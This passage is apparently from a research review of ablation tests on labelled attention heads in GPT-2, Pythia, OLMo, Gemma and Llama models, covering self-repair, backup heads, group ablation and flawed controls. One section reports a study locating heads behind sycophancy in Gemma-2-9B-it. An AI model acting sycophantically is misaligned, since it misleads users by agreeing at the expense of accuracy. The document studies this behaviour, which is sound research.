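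Huang then tested whether the five heads matter for copying in particular by subtracting their effect on the addition task from their effect on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads, and the p-value was 0.078. The heads had about two thirds as much effect on addition, which involves no copying, as on copying. Huang committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274, while the effect on copying still clearly exceeded both controls. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats with a p-value of 0.001, so task-specific heads can pass this test. The evidence from GPT-2 small supports the claim that the five heads matter, but not that they matter specifically to copying.

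Huang used only zero ablation, one split of the data and one comparison task. A mean or resample ablation might change the list, especially for layer 0, where an unusual output affects all later layers.

### Xu's induction ablations

These checks help interpret Xu's ablations of induction heads in three larger models. The table gives the earlier results at the 50× cutoff as correct answers out of 2,000 and adds a matched-random control, which removes the same number of other heads from the same layers.

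| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Control heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The models get few answers right even before any heads are removed. The right answer is one of about 9,900 tokens, so guessing would give roughly 0.2 correct answers in 2,000, and even 20 correct answers show some real ability. But removing the labelled heads from OLMo 1B only lowered the count from 20 to 1, a smaller change than removing the control heads, which raised it from 20 to 44. In OLMoE, removing the control heads eliminated 70 of the 96 correct answers, so most of the damage there could come from losing almost any four heads in those layers. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers that are related to induction. A log-probability measure would have used all 2,000 sequences instead of the few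 that the models got right.

Xu also reports an experiment that removes the eight or nine previous-token heads in each model and measures induction again. Its control results are identical to those in the table above for all three models (4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%). Controls that remove different numbers of heads from different layers are very unlikely to give the same three figures, so one set is probably a copy of the other. At least one of the two experiments therefore has no reliable published control.

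The controls also vary a great deal from draw to draw. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, Xu removed 11 random heads to match the 11 that pass a 10× cutoff. Accuracy rose from 4% to 36%, or from 81 correct answers to 721. Xu then made eight more draws:

| Model | Intact | First draw | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
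| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

Removing 11 heads at random from the same layers of Pythia 1B can multiply accuracy by nine or cut it by more than four fifths. Xu tried several ablations to identify the heads behind the jump to 36% but found no consistent explanation. Results for OLMo 1B vary much less. None of its nine random draws brought accuracy below 0.75%, or 15 correct answers, so the fall to 1 correct answer is more convincing than one would expect from the small baseline.

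Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a researcher cannot tell from one draw whether a small effect is typical. The control for Pythia 1B's three induction heads gave 4.40%, close to the intact model's 4.05%, and Xu did not repeat it. By Huang's formula, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one draw and 0.1 with nine.

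### When nothing happens

A behaviour can survive the ablation of a labelled head even if the model normally uses that head, because the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. The first known case was in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the Mary and John example. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and named it the Hydra effect in 2023.

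Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head in Pythia 1B on a million tokens and found that later parts of the model made up for the loss of many heads, though on average only partly. The repair varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

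Part of the repair needs no other head. Before it computes its scores, the model divides its running state by a scaling factor proportional to the size of that state, a step known as LayerNorm. Removing a head tends to shrink the state, so the division makes everything else larger. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the one after it, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{change in direct effect}).$$

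A hypothetical head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose score is 10. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the score by 0.07, so a useful head appears harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw this with zero ablation in Pythia 160M. On the tokens where one last-layer head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

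They estimated that LayerNorm accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for no more than 4.5% in their experiments. The two figures are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a component's value with its value on a similar statement, which does not necessarily shrink the state.

### Backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much backup heads mask the effect of ablation in the Mary and John circuit. Three name-mover heads are mainly responsible for raising the score of "Mary" above that of "John". In the intact model the gap is 2.57. With all three heads ablated it is still 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Testing the name-mover label this way would suggest that the three heads hardly matter.

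Gong and colleagues also proved that no score computed for one head at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. Their method ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They measured how often a known backup outranked another head, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 94% for the new method. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads at a similar depth whose removal did similar damage, the new method's rate fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.

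The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues used the method to find backups for induction heads in eight other models. The heads it picked were better than random heads in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. For induction, adding heads further down the score ranking may work almost as well.

Ahmad and colleagues think "backup" heads are better described as counterweights, which oppose other components in the intact model, than as spares that switch on when another head fails. They varied the dose of an intervention on the one or two neurons that carry most of a true-or-false answer and measured how other components, mostly neurons too, responded. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump, but 68 of the 81 components responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights to the main neurons.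 Removing the main neurons takes away what the counterweights oppose, so the answer partly survives. *Copy Suppression* (2023) fits this account. It traced 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small after the loss of the name movers to two heads that normally push the predicted name down. The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the account fits seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary and John circuit.

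On both accounts, a null result from removing a head underestimates what the head does. It shows at most that the model can do without the head while the rest of the model is intact.

### Ablating on the wrong text

Removing a head can also appear to have no effect because of the text used in the test. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets, then forced every head to attend evenly. The ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on the kind of sequences used in training, but often changed it a great deal on an unfamiliar kind. The effects on the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

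They also found that a head's attention pattern can predict a behaviour that the head weakens. Models with heads that track whether brackets nest properly were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences, yet ablating attention in models with one subtype of these heads made them follow the rule better. An ablation test that only checks whether behaviour changes would count these heads as supporting the rule, so the direction of the change matters too.

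### Group ablation

Removing all the heads of a type at once stops them from covering for one another. In one of the six copies of Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the heads that retrieve the code word are four in layer 0:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| L0H3 | 83.1% |
| L0H6 | 80.7% |
| L0H14 | 77.2% |
| L0H15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 84.7% |

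Removing the four heads one at a time produces drops that add up to 37 percentage points, but removing them together produces a drop of 69. A researcher who tested the heads one by one and required a drop of at least 5 points would have rejected two of them.

What group ablation cannot do is show how the heads in the group work together. Suppose two heads, P and Q, support a behaviour, and the table gives the fraction of it that is lost:

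| Arrangement | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P feeds Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P does all the work | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a head that does nothing can pass the test if it is grouped with a head that contributes. Only the single ablations show the difference, and in the first row even they don't help unless the researcher also knows the joint result.

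Induction is an example of the second row. Removing Xu's eight or nine previous-token heads reduces induction accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE, about as much as removing the induction heads does. From the group results alone, either set could be the heads that do induction. In the standard account, the previous-token heads supply information the induction heads need, but the evidence for that order comes from the attention patterns and which layers the heads are in, not from the ablation.

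Ablating more heads also does more general damage. Ablating all 16 heads in layer 0 of the code-word model lowers accuracy to 12.9%, only slightly below the 15.1% from ablating the four heads. But it raises the model's prediction error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, compared with 1.82 when only the four are ablated. This problem would be severe for a survey that ablates a common type, such as first-token heads in a model where they are the majority.

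Finally, a group test covers only the heads the researcher chose. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers usually choose groups by label instead of trying them all. In another of the six copies, Xu's method picked four heads in layers 6 and 7. Removing them cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%, so the group passed its control. But removing the same four layer-0 heads as in the first copy, which the method had not picked here, cut accuracy to 25.1%. The control could not show this because it removed only heads from layers 6 and 7.

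## How often do labels fail the removal test?

Researchers would have to label every head in a model and then ablate every labeled head to measure a failure rate for a whole survey. None of the studies in the table below did this. Each tested heads that its authors had picked, so the failure rates in the table may not hold for other heads.

Most of the rows come from two papers by Xu, one on simple patterns such as induction and one on longer tasks. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for heads behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity.

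For groups of heads in Xu's papers, a label fails if ablating the group lowers accuracy by less than three times as much as ablating random heads. Xu requires a group to meet this cutoff before calling it a cause. The other rows use each study's own conclusions.

| Study | Model | Label | Tested | Failed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 124M parameters | Induction | 3 single heads | 0 | None for single heads |
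| Xu | 124M parameters | Previous-token | 3 single heads | 3 | None for single heads |
| Xu | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Induction | 3 groups | 1 | 1 random draw |
| Xu | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Five task patterns | 15 groups | 9 | 10 random draws (1 for variable binding) |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | One kind of sycophancy | 3 single heads | 2 | Same head under other personas |
| Pinier and colleagues | 17 models | Novelty | Up to 30% of heads | Yes | 5 random sets |
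| Pinier and colleagues | 17 models | Repetition | Up to 30% of heads | No | 5 random sets |

The induction group that failed is OLMoE's, where random heads from the same layers did almost three quarters as much damage.

### Fifteen groups in three models

The largest set of tests is in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, which covers four tasks. One uses the Mary and John sentences. In greater-than, the model completes a sentence such as "The siege lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a series of days, months, ordinals or numbers. In variable binding, it reads where two people live, each in a different city, and then has to complete a sentence about where one of them lives.

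For each task, Xu scored every head by how much it attends from the last token to the token the task seems to depend on. Xu took the five highest-scoring heads and replaced their outputs with their averages over the test prompts. The Mary and John sentences have two such groups of five, the name movers and the S-Inhibition heads. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average change after ablating five random heads from the same layers in brackets.

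| What the heads attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (name movers) | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| John (S-Inhibition) | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Starting year (greater-than) | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Latest item (successor) | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Right city (variable binding) | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (about −6) |

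Nine of the 15 groups fail the removal test at the 3× cutoff. Every pattern fails in at least one model, and the successor pattern fails in all three.

That 60% failure rate is an imperfect measure of how often labels are wrong, because one of the nine failures was unavoidable. All five of OLMo 1B's successor heads are in layer 0, and ablating them lowers accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating any five heads in layer 0 lowers it by 57.5 points on average. Passing the test would require a drop three times as large, which is impossible from 80.5%. Xu warns that this control is weak for heads in the first layers, where the model does its basic processing of the input.

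Two other groups of heads fail when judged by accuracy but arguably pass when judged by the gap between the scores of competing answers. In OLMo 1B, ablating the greater-than heads leaves accuracy near 99%, but it shrinks the gap between the scores of later and earlier years by 1.98, from about 5. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads does not lower accuracy, but the average gap between Mary's score and John's falls from 3.95 to 0.95, which cuts the odds in Mary's favour from roughly 50 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. If both groups count as passes, seven of the 15 fail. Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong main measure for ablation studies and recommends reporting both accuracy and the score gap, though the published ten-draw controls cover only accuracy.

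Some labels were wrong even as descriptions of attention. The top successor head in Pythia 1B, L3H5, puts 7% of its attention on the latest item and 91% on the one before it. It is also the previous-token head with a selectivity of 98 million. It ranks first because the successor score divides attention to the latest item by average attention to other tokens, and that average evidently leaves out the previous token. If the average had included the 91%, L3H5 would have scored below 1 instead of 9.5.

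### The Mary and John sentences

On 500 sentences, all three models almost always give Mary a higher score than John. Pythia 1B ranks the right name first among all words in 90.4% of cases, OLMo 1B in 87.8% and OLMoE in 58.6%. OLMoE's figure is lower because its top-ranked word is often not a name.

Pythia 1B's best name mover has by far the highest attention score of the three models, yet Pythia 1B is the only one that does not lose accuracy when its name movers are ablated. Its accuracy rises by 7 points, which may be noise, since ablating random heads raised it by 2.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.0. Pythia 1B depends most on its previous-token heads, and ablating them lowers its accuracy by 82 points. Xu's explanation is that the model has already computed the answer by about layer 9, and that the name movers attend to Mary without adding anything.

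Another of Xu's results makes this explanation doubtful. Ablating the S-Inhibition heads alone lowers Pythia 1B's score by 33 points, but ablating them together with the name movers lowers it by 53 and makes the model prefer John. So the name movers seem to contribute about 20 points once the S-Inhibition heads are missing. Removing only the name movers may look harmless because the S-Inhibition heads compensate. Xu does not give a random control for ablating all ten heads, so some of the extra drop could come from removing any ten heads.

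In OLMo 1B, ablating the S-Inhibition heads lowers accuracy by 32 points, the largest drop of any group. Xu first compared this with one random draw of control heads, whose ablation raised accuracy by 5 points, and called the ratio infinite. Over ten draws, ablating control heads lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, which makes the ratio 4.8×, but the paper's list of examples still has the infinite figure. Ablating the name movers lowers accuracy by 17 points, which is within one standard deviation of the random average.

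In OLMoE, removing the name movers has the largest effect, at 18 points. That is 34× the average effect of removing random heads. This ratio is the largest that Xu reports for the name-mover or S-Inhibition heads, mainly because the random average happens to be close to zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the true random average could easily lie anywhere between about −3.7 and +2.7, so the ratio could be anything from about 5× upward. Counting the standard deviations between each group and its control is a fairer comparison. The gap is 3.4 standard deviations for the OLMoE name movers, 3.9 for the S-Inhibition heads in Pythia 1B and 2.7 for those in OLMo 1B, so the three results are about equally strong, although their ratios are 34×, 7.4× and 4.8×.

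The circuit that researchers originally found for this task in GPT-2 small includes induction heads. In the three larger models, ablating these heads lowers performance by 1, 3 and 1 points. The same heads passed the test on repeated random tokens in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, so whether the induction label passes in those two models depends on the task.

### When removing heads helps

Pythia 1B gets 49.0% of the variable-binding prompts right. When Xu ablated the five heads that attend most to the correct city, accuracy rose to 86.4%. Ablating each of the five alone also raised accuracy, by 13 to 23 points.

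Four of these heads attend mostly to the first token. Xu suggests that they add a first-token signal that competes with the real computation. Xu then excludes first-token heads and takes the next best five. Removing those five together lowers performance by 16.2 points, and Xu treats them as the model's real circuit for the task. But L7H2 is in both groups, and removing it alone improves performance.

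Excluding first-token heads also fails in OLMo 1B, where all five of the heads that attend most to the right city are first-token heads. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three of them, raises it by 13 points for another, and barely changes it for the fifth. Removing the group that remains after the exclusion lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the filter discards the heads that affect accuracy most.

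Xu generally advises ablating heads one at a time, arguing that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. The Pythia 1B result does not fit this. Five gains of at least 13 points each add up to at least 65, but the group gained 37 and could not have gained more than 51.

An ablation can also produce a measured gain without improving the model. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They attributed this to ablation damaging ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning to get right. Pythia 1B often answers with a word that isn't a city, so it could show a similar gain if the ablation merely suppressed those words. But the gap between the right city's score and the wrong one's also rose by 1.04, so the model's preference for the right city did improve.

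### Five outcomes

Xu sorts the results into five outcomes and gives examples of each:

| Outcome | Rule | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect in that model on that task, and at least 3× the random average | 7 |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and at least 3×, but another group has a larger effect | 3 |
| Correlate | Little or no effect, although the heads have the expected pattern | 1 |
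| Interferer | Removal helps, for the group and for its members | 1 |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the random average (at most 2×) | 3 |

Xu names an outcome for only 15 of the 39 combinations of task, model and group. The 39 include the induction and previous-token heads, which Xu also ablated on every task. The 15 named outcomes illustrate the categories, so the last column is not a tally, and the seven primary causes do not imply a pass rate of 7 in 15.

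Some of the examples also don't fit the category definitions. The OLMo 1B name movers are listed as a secondary cause, but at 1.8× and less than one standard deviation from the control, they meet the definition of a null. Ablating the OLMoE previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points on the Mary and John sentences, but Xu lists them as a null because no single head produced the gain. The ablation may just have stopped OLMoE from putting function words ahead of names. The Pythia 1B name movers are a correlate, but Xu calls them a borderline interferer.

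The difference between primary and secondary causes can be very small. On the greater-than task, OLMoE's previous-token heads are primary because ablating them lowers performance by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the greater-than heads. That difference is seven of the 500 prompts. The order reverses when the effect is measured by the score gap, which drops by 2.21 for the previous-token heads and 2.33 for the greater-than heads.

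Four of the seven primary causes are groups of previous-token heads, and the table of ten-draw controls has no row for these groups. Xu writes that they have separate, clean controls but does not give the numbers. The missing numbers matter because many previous-token heads are in the first few layers, where random ablations do the most damage.

The paper's main claim is that no two of its 12 task-model pairs have the same primary cause with a comparable effect size. But previous-token heads are the primary cause of variable binding in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, with losses of 32.0 and 37.6 points, which seem comparable. The data better support the weaker claim that a type of head that matters for a task in one model may not matter for it in another.

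### Three previous-token heads that barely mattered

In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu ablated the six heads whose outputs had varied most over training. Induction accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, while ablating random heads lowered it to 10.6%. The first drop is 2.8 times the second (15.3 points against 5.5), although Xu describes it as about four times.

Only three of the six are induction heads. The other three, L6H10, L1H9 and L1H11, are previous-token heads, and ablating any one of them lowers performance by at most 1 point. Xu calls them false positives. The ranking failed here because it selects heads with varied outputs, regardless of what they do. Nothing suggests that the "previous-token" label is wrong.

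Induction may still depend on these heads despite the small effects. Several previous-token heads may give induction heads the same information, and ablating eight of them at once destroyed induction in Pythia 1B. For the smaller model, Xu does not report the effect of ablating the three together while leaving the induction heads intact.

### Heads that matter without the expected pattern

A detector can also miss heads that matter. Five heads in Pythia 1B provide most of its greater-than ability. Ablating them lowers performance by 69 points, while ablating all the model's induction heads or all its previous-token heads lowers it by less than 1. The six standard types don't show that these five heads share a function, since one is labeled an induction head, three are labeled first-token heads and one is unclassified.

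Jain and colleagues found mismatches in both directions in Gemma-2-9B-it. They put the model in 948 situations with some social pressure to agree, and gave it personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For 96 heads in six layers, they used six metrics, such as how spread out the attention is and how much of it falls on the persona description, to compare attention and output under each persona with those under a neutral one. They then set each head's output to zero and measured the change in the next-token prediction as a KL divergence (0 means no change).

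The researchers expected L30H13 to be specific to avoiding conflict, L30H15 to winning approval and L18H12 to warmth. Only L18H12 behaved as expected. Removing either of the other two changed the prediction by less than 0.00025 under every persona, while removing L22H1, a general-purpose head, changed it by 0.012 to 0.018. L26H12's attention shifted more than any other head's, but removing it also made little difference. The researchers conclude that the persona causes this shift in attention and that the shift does not drive the model's behaviour.

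L30H7 is the opposite case. None of the six metrics flagged it, yet Jain and colleagues call it the most sycophancy-specific head they tested. Part of this claim rests on a ratio that they seem to have read backwards. They divide the effect of zeroing a head by the effect of replacing its output with an average, and get 13 to 23 for L30H7. They take a high ratio to mean that the average cannot stand in for the head, but in that case replacing the output would do a lot of damage and the ratio would be low. The comparison between personas is better evidence. Zeroing L30H7 disrupts the warmth persona 2.34 times as much as the other two on average. So the metrics did miss a head whose role depends on the persona, but it is less clear how much the head matters.

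All the effects in this study are small. Ablating the ten most important heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of ablating a whole layer. The heads also interact. Under the warmth persona, removing L22H11 alone changed the prediction by 0.011, but removing it together with L22H10 changed it by only 0.004. A label could therefore pass the test when one head is removed and fail when both are.

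### Attending to the answer without using it

Pinier and colleagues used a puzzle in which people see seven icons that follow a pattern, such as AAABAAA, and choose the eighth. They recorded people's brain activity with EEG and gave 17 language models (3 to 72 billion parameters) a version made of words or symbols. They scored each head by how closely the similarities among its outputs for eight patterns matched those among the brain signals.

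In Llama-3.1-70B, many of the 20 most brain-like heads had one of two attention profiles. Novelty heads attend to the symbol that appears only once (the B in AAABAAA), and repetition heads attend to repeated symbols. The researchers turned the two profiles into templates and labelled any head whose profile correlated with either template at 0.5 or above. On average across the models, 46.7% of all heads received the novelty label and 17.5% the repetition label. A survey using this detector would classify almost two thirds of all heads.

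One study set heads to zero in order of how well they matched a template and compared the result with removing random sets of the same size. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads, about 16% of the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Across the 17 models, removing novelty heads almost never lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and with 30% of heads removed, accuracy was 14 points higher than with random removal. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than random removal.

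The random sets in this comparison match the novelty heads in number but not in layer, which is a weakness. Xu's controls show that random heads in the first layer can be far more important than others. If novelty heads are mostly in later layers, removing them would look harmless compared with removing a random set drawn from the whole model. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help.

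The novelty label accurately describes what these heads attend to. In Llama-3.1-70B, a head's match to the template correlated at 0.73 with the share of its attention on the symbol that appears once. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is also the right answer, so these heads attend to the answer, as Pythia 1B's name movers do. The model can still do most of the task without them.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

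The heads that mattered most in the study of brain-like heads are function-vector heads, which researchers identify by their causal effects. They take a head's average output on prompts with solved examples, insert it into a prompt with scrambled examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Pinier and colleagues found that removing the heads with the largest effects, up to 12.5% of all heads, lowered performance by 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered it by at most 12.8 points more than random removal, and reaching that difference took almost twice as many heads.

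*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that function-vector heads and induction heads overlap little, and that function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers. When the paper ablates heads of each type, it finds that function-vector heads drive in-context learning, which counts against the suggestion by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads might account for most of it. However, heads of each type also have relatively high scores for the other type, so the boundary between the groups depends on the cutoffs.

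Researchers choose function-vector heads for their effect on the answer, so these heads should do better in ablation tests than induction heads chosen by attention alone. The test is only partly circular, because Pinier and colleagues chose the heads on open-ended questions and ablated them on multiple-choice ones, and because inserting an output is a different intervention from removing it. The comparison mostly shows that a score based on effects predicts other effects better than a score based on attention does, and the size of the gap suggests that it predicts them much better.

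### Is a label false if the head doesn't matter?

A label that describes where a head attends can be true even if the model does not need the head, so failing the removal test does not refute "previous-token head". Failure counts more against "name mover" and "S-Inhibition", which describe functions. If Pythia 1B's name movers do not help it produce the name, the label is wrong about what they do, even though they attend to Mary. "Induction head" is an intermediate case because its 2022 definition includes copying, which many surveys do not check.

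Surveys often claim to do more than count attention patterns. Xu, for example, describes the 17–19% of heads that received labels in three smaller models as doing "identifiable specialized computation". Those labels are based on attention alone. In the 124-million-parameter model, 28 heads have labels, but Xu reports single-head ablations for only six of them.

Attention is weak evidence for the larger claim. Pinier and colleagues found that the function-vector heads tend to attend to the same symbol as the novelty heads on the five patterns where that symbol is the answer. A researcher therefore could not tell from a head's attention which group it belonged to, although one group is essential to the task and the other is nearly dispensable.

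A second reply is that the head may matter for a different task. Pythia 1B provides some evidence for this. L8H5 is one of the five greater-than heads, and L8H7 and L12H1 are S-Inhibition heads, so all three belong to groups that pass a test. But removing any one of them makes the model better at variable binding, so a result on one task is weak evidence of a head's value on others.

This reply can excuse any failure, because there is always another task, but researchers can test it by trying more tasks. Pinier and colleagues tried eight in Llama-3.1-70B, including prose, retrieval and induction. Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing a typical random set on seven of them, and on prose the damage was within the random range. Novelty heads may still be useful on some other task, but anyone who claims this would now have to identify the task.

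A third reply is that the cutoff may cause the failure, since a top-k rule labels heads even in a model that has none of the type. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of heads in each layer by copy score and compares the effect of removing them with the effect of removing the same number of random heads. In a layer with fewer than 50 heads, 2% is less than one head, so the rule presumably rounds up to one per layer, including layers too early for induction. If a group chosen this way fails the removal test, the type may still be real. The cutoff probably explains some of Xu's nine failures, such as the low-scoring name movers in OLMo 1B.

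These replies affect even the smallest count. Xu ablated six heads one at a time, and three of the ablations barely affected induction. Half of the labels failed if a previous-token head has to matter for induction. If it only has to attend to the previous token, none failed, and the ablations tested just three labels.

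## What share of heads does no detector explain?

Researchers can run a removal test only on heads that have a label. The number of heads left unlabelled depends on how many heads the researchers screened and how many types they looked for. Xu claims that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised computation, regardless of model size. If so, more than 80% of heads in a typical model would have no known function.

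### The 17–19% figure

The figure comes from three models. In each one, Xu applied the six standard types and the 30× cutoff only to the heads with the most varied outputs.

| Model | Heads | Screened | Labelled | Labelled share of all heads | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M parameters | 144 | 30 | 28 | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 16.9% | 20.8% |

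The last column is the number of screened heads divided by the total number of heads. It is 20.8% in every row because Xu chose 80 heads in the largest model to match 30 out of 144. The labelled share is therefore 20.8% times the fraction of screened heads that fit a type, so it falls between 17% and 19% whenever that fraction is between about 82% and 91%.

The share of heads that get a label depends on the length of the list. In Pythia 410M, the top 30 heads include 27 labelled ones (7.0% of the model), the top 50 include 45 (11.7%) and the top 80 include 65 (16.9%). Labels had not run out by rank 80, since 20 of the 30 heads ranked 51 to 80 got one. Xu's justification for the list length is also circular. It sets the length at about 18% of a model's heads because 17–19% of heads are specialised, but that figure itself depends on the list length.

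The counts in the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent. The breakdown by type gives 28 labelled heads for Pythia 160M, which would raise its share to 19.4%, and the breakdown for Pythia 410M adds up to 79 heads instead of 80. Xu also says the figure holds over an 8× range of model sizes, but Pythia 410M is only 3.3 times as large as the 124-million-parameter model.

### Counting the heads below the top of the list

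Xu did publish a whole-model count for first-token heads. In the 124-million-parameter model, 29 of 144 heads (20.1%) meet the same 30× cutoff, and none of them is in the top 30. Adding them to the 28 already labeled brings coverage to 57 heads, or 39.6%. Of the remaining 87, Xu screened two and could not label them, and gives no labels for the other 85. The unclassified share could therefore be anywhere from 1.4% (only those two) to 60.4% (all 87).

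The correction is larger in Pythia 410M. Xu writes that at least 70% of its 384 heads, or 269, are first-token heads. The top 80 include 44 heads of other types, so coverage is at least 313 heads, or 81.5%, compared with the published 16.9%. At most 18.5% of the heads are unclassified.

The published figures count some first-token heads as specialised, 6 in Pythia 160M and 20 in Pythia 410M. Xu could argue that none should count because they are mostly idle, but the share would then be 19.4% in the 124-million-parameter model, 15.3% in Pythia 160M and about 11.5% in Pythia 410M, falling as the models get larger. The share looks constant only if it includes the first-token heads near the top of the ranking and leaves out the rest.

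Another of Xu's arguments does not depend on the list length. The ranking score drops quickly over the first heads and then levels off. The bend comes at head 30 in the 124-million-parameter model (20.8% of its heads), head 23 in Pythia 160M (16.0%) and head 70 in Pythia 410M (18.2%). This is some evidence that a similar fraction of heads in each model have varied outputs. It does not show that the other heads lack a function, because most of Pythia 410M's induction heads, including the strongest, ranked outside the top 30.

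### The shares above the noise floor

Xu also reports that a separate method arrives at the same band. It counts the heads whose induction selectivity is higher than random target tokens would produce:

| Model | Heads above the floor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 26 of 144 | 18.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 71 of 384 | 18.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 33 of 128 | 25.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 12 of 256 | 4.7% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 70 of 256 | 27.3% |

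Xu calls the agreement in the first two rows strong evidence that the band is a real property of the Pythia models, but the two methods count different things. The noise-floor count covers one type, induction, at a very low bar of about 2×. The earlier count covers six types at 30×, and only one of the 65 labelled heads in Pythia 410M is an induction head. The 71 heads above the floor may therefore be largely different from the 65 labelled ones, and Xu does not report the overlap. If Xu had computed a noise floor for each of the six types, many more than 71 heads would probably have cleared at least one.

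The other three models fall outside the band, and Xu concludes that the share is constant within a model family but not across families. But one of those three, Pythia 1B, is in the same family as the first two, and its share is 25.8%. The five shares are spread over 23 percentage points, so two could easily be close together by chance.

### Labels from the weights

A survey can also label heads without running the model on any text. Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this with the OV circuit in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied a head's value and output weights by the model's token embeddings on both sides to get a table $M$ with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry $M_{s,t}$ is how strongly the head raises the score of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$.

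They then wrote lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. A head's score for a relation $R$ is the fraction of pairs for which the right answer is among the head's top $k$ tokens:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right],$$

where $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $k$ is 10 for most relations. The cutoff is 15%. GPT-2 xl has 43 usable country–capital pairs, so a head gets that label if it ranks the right capital in its top 10 for at least 7 countries.

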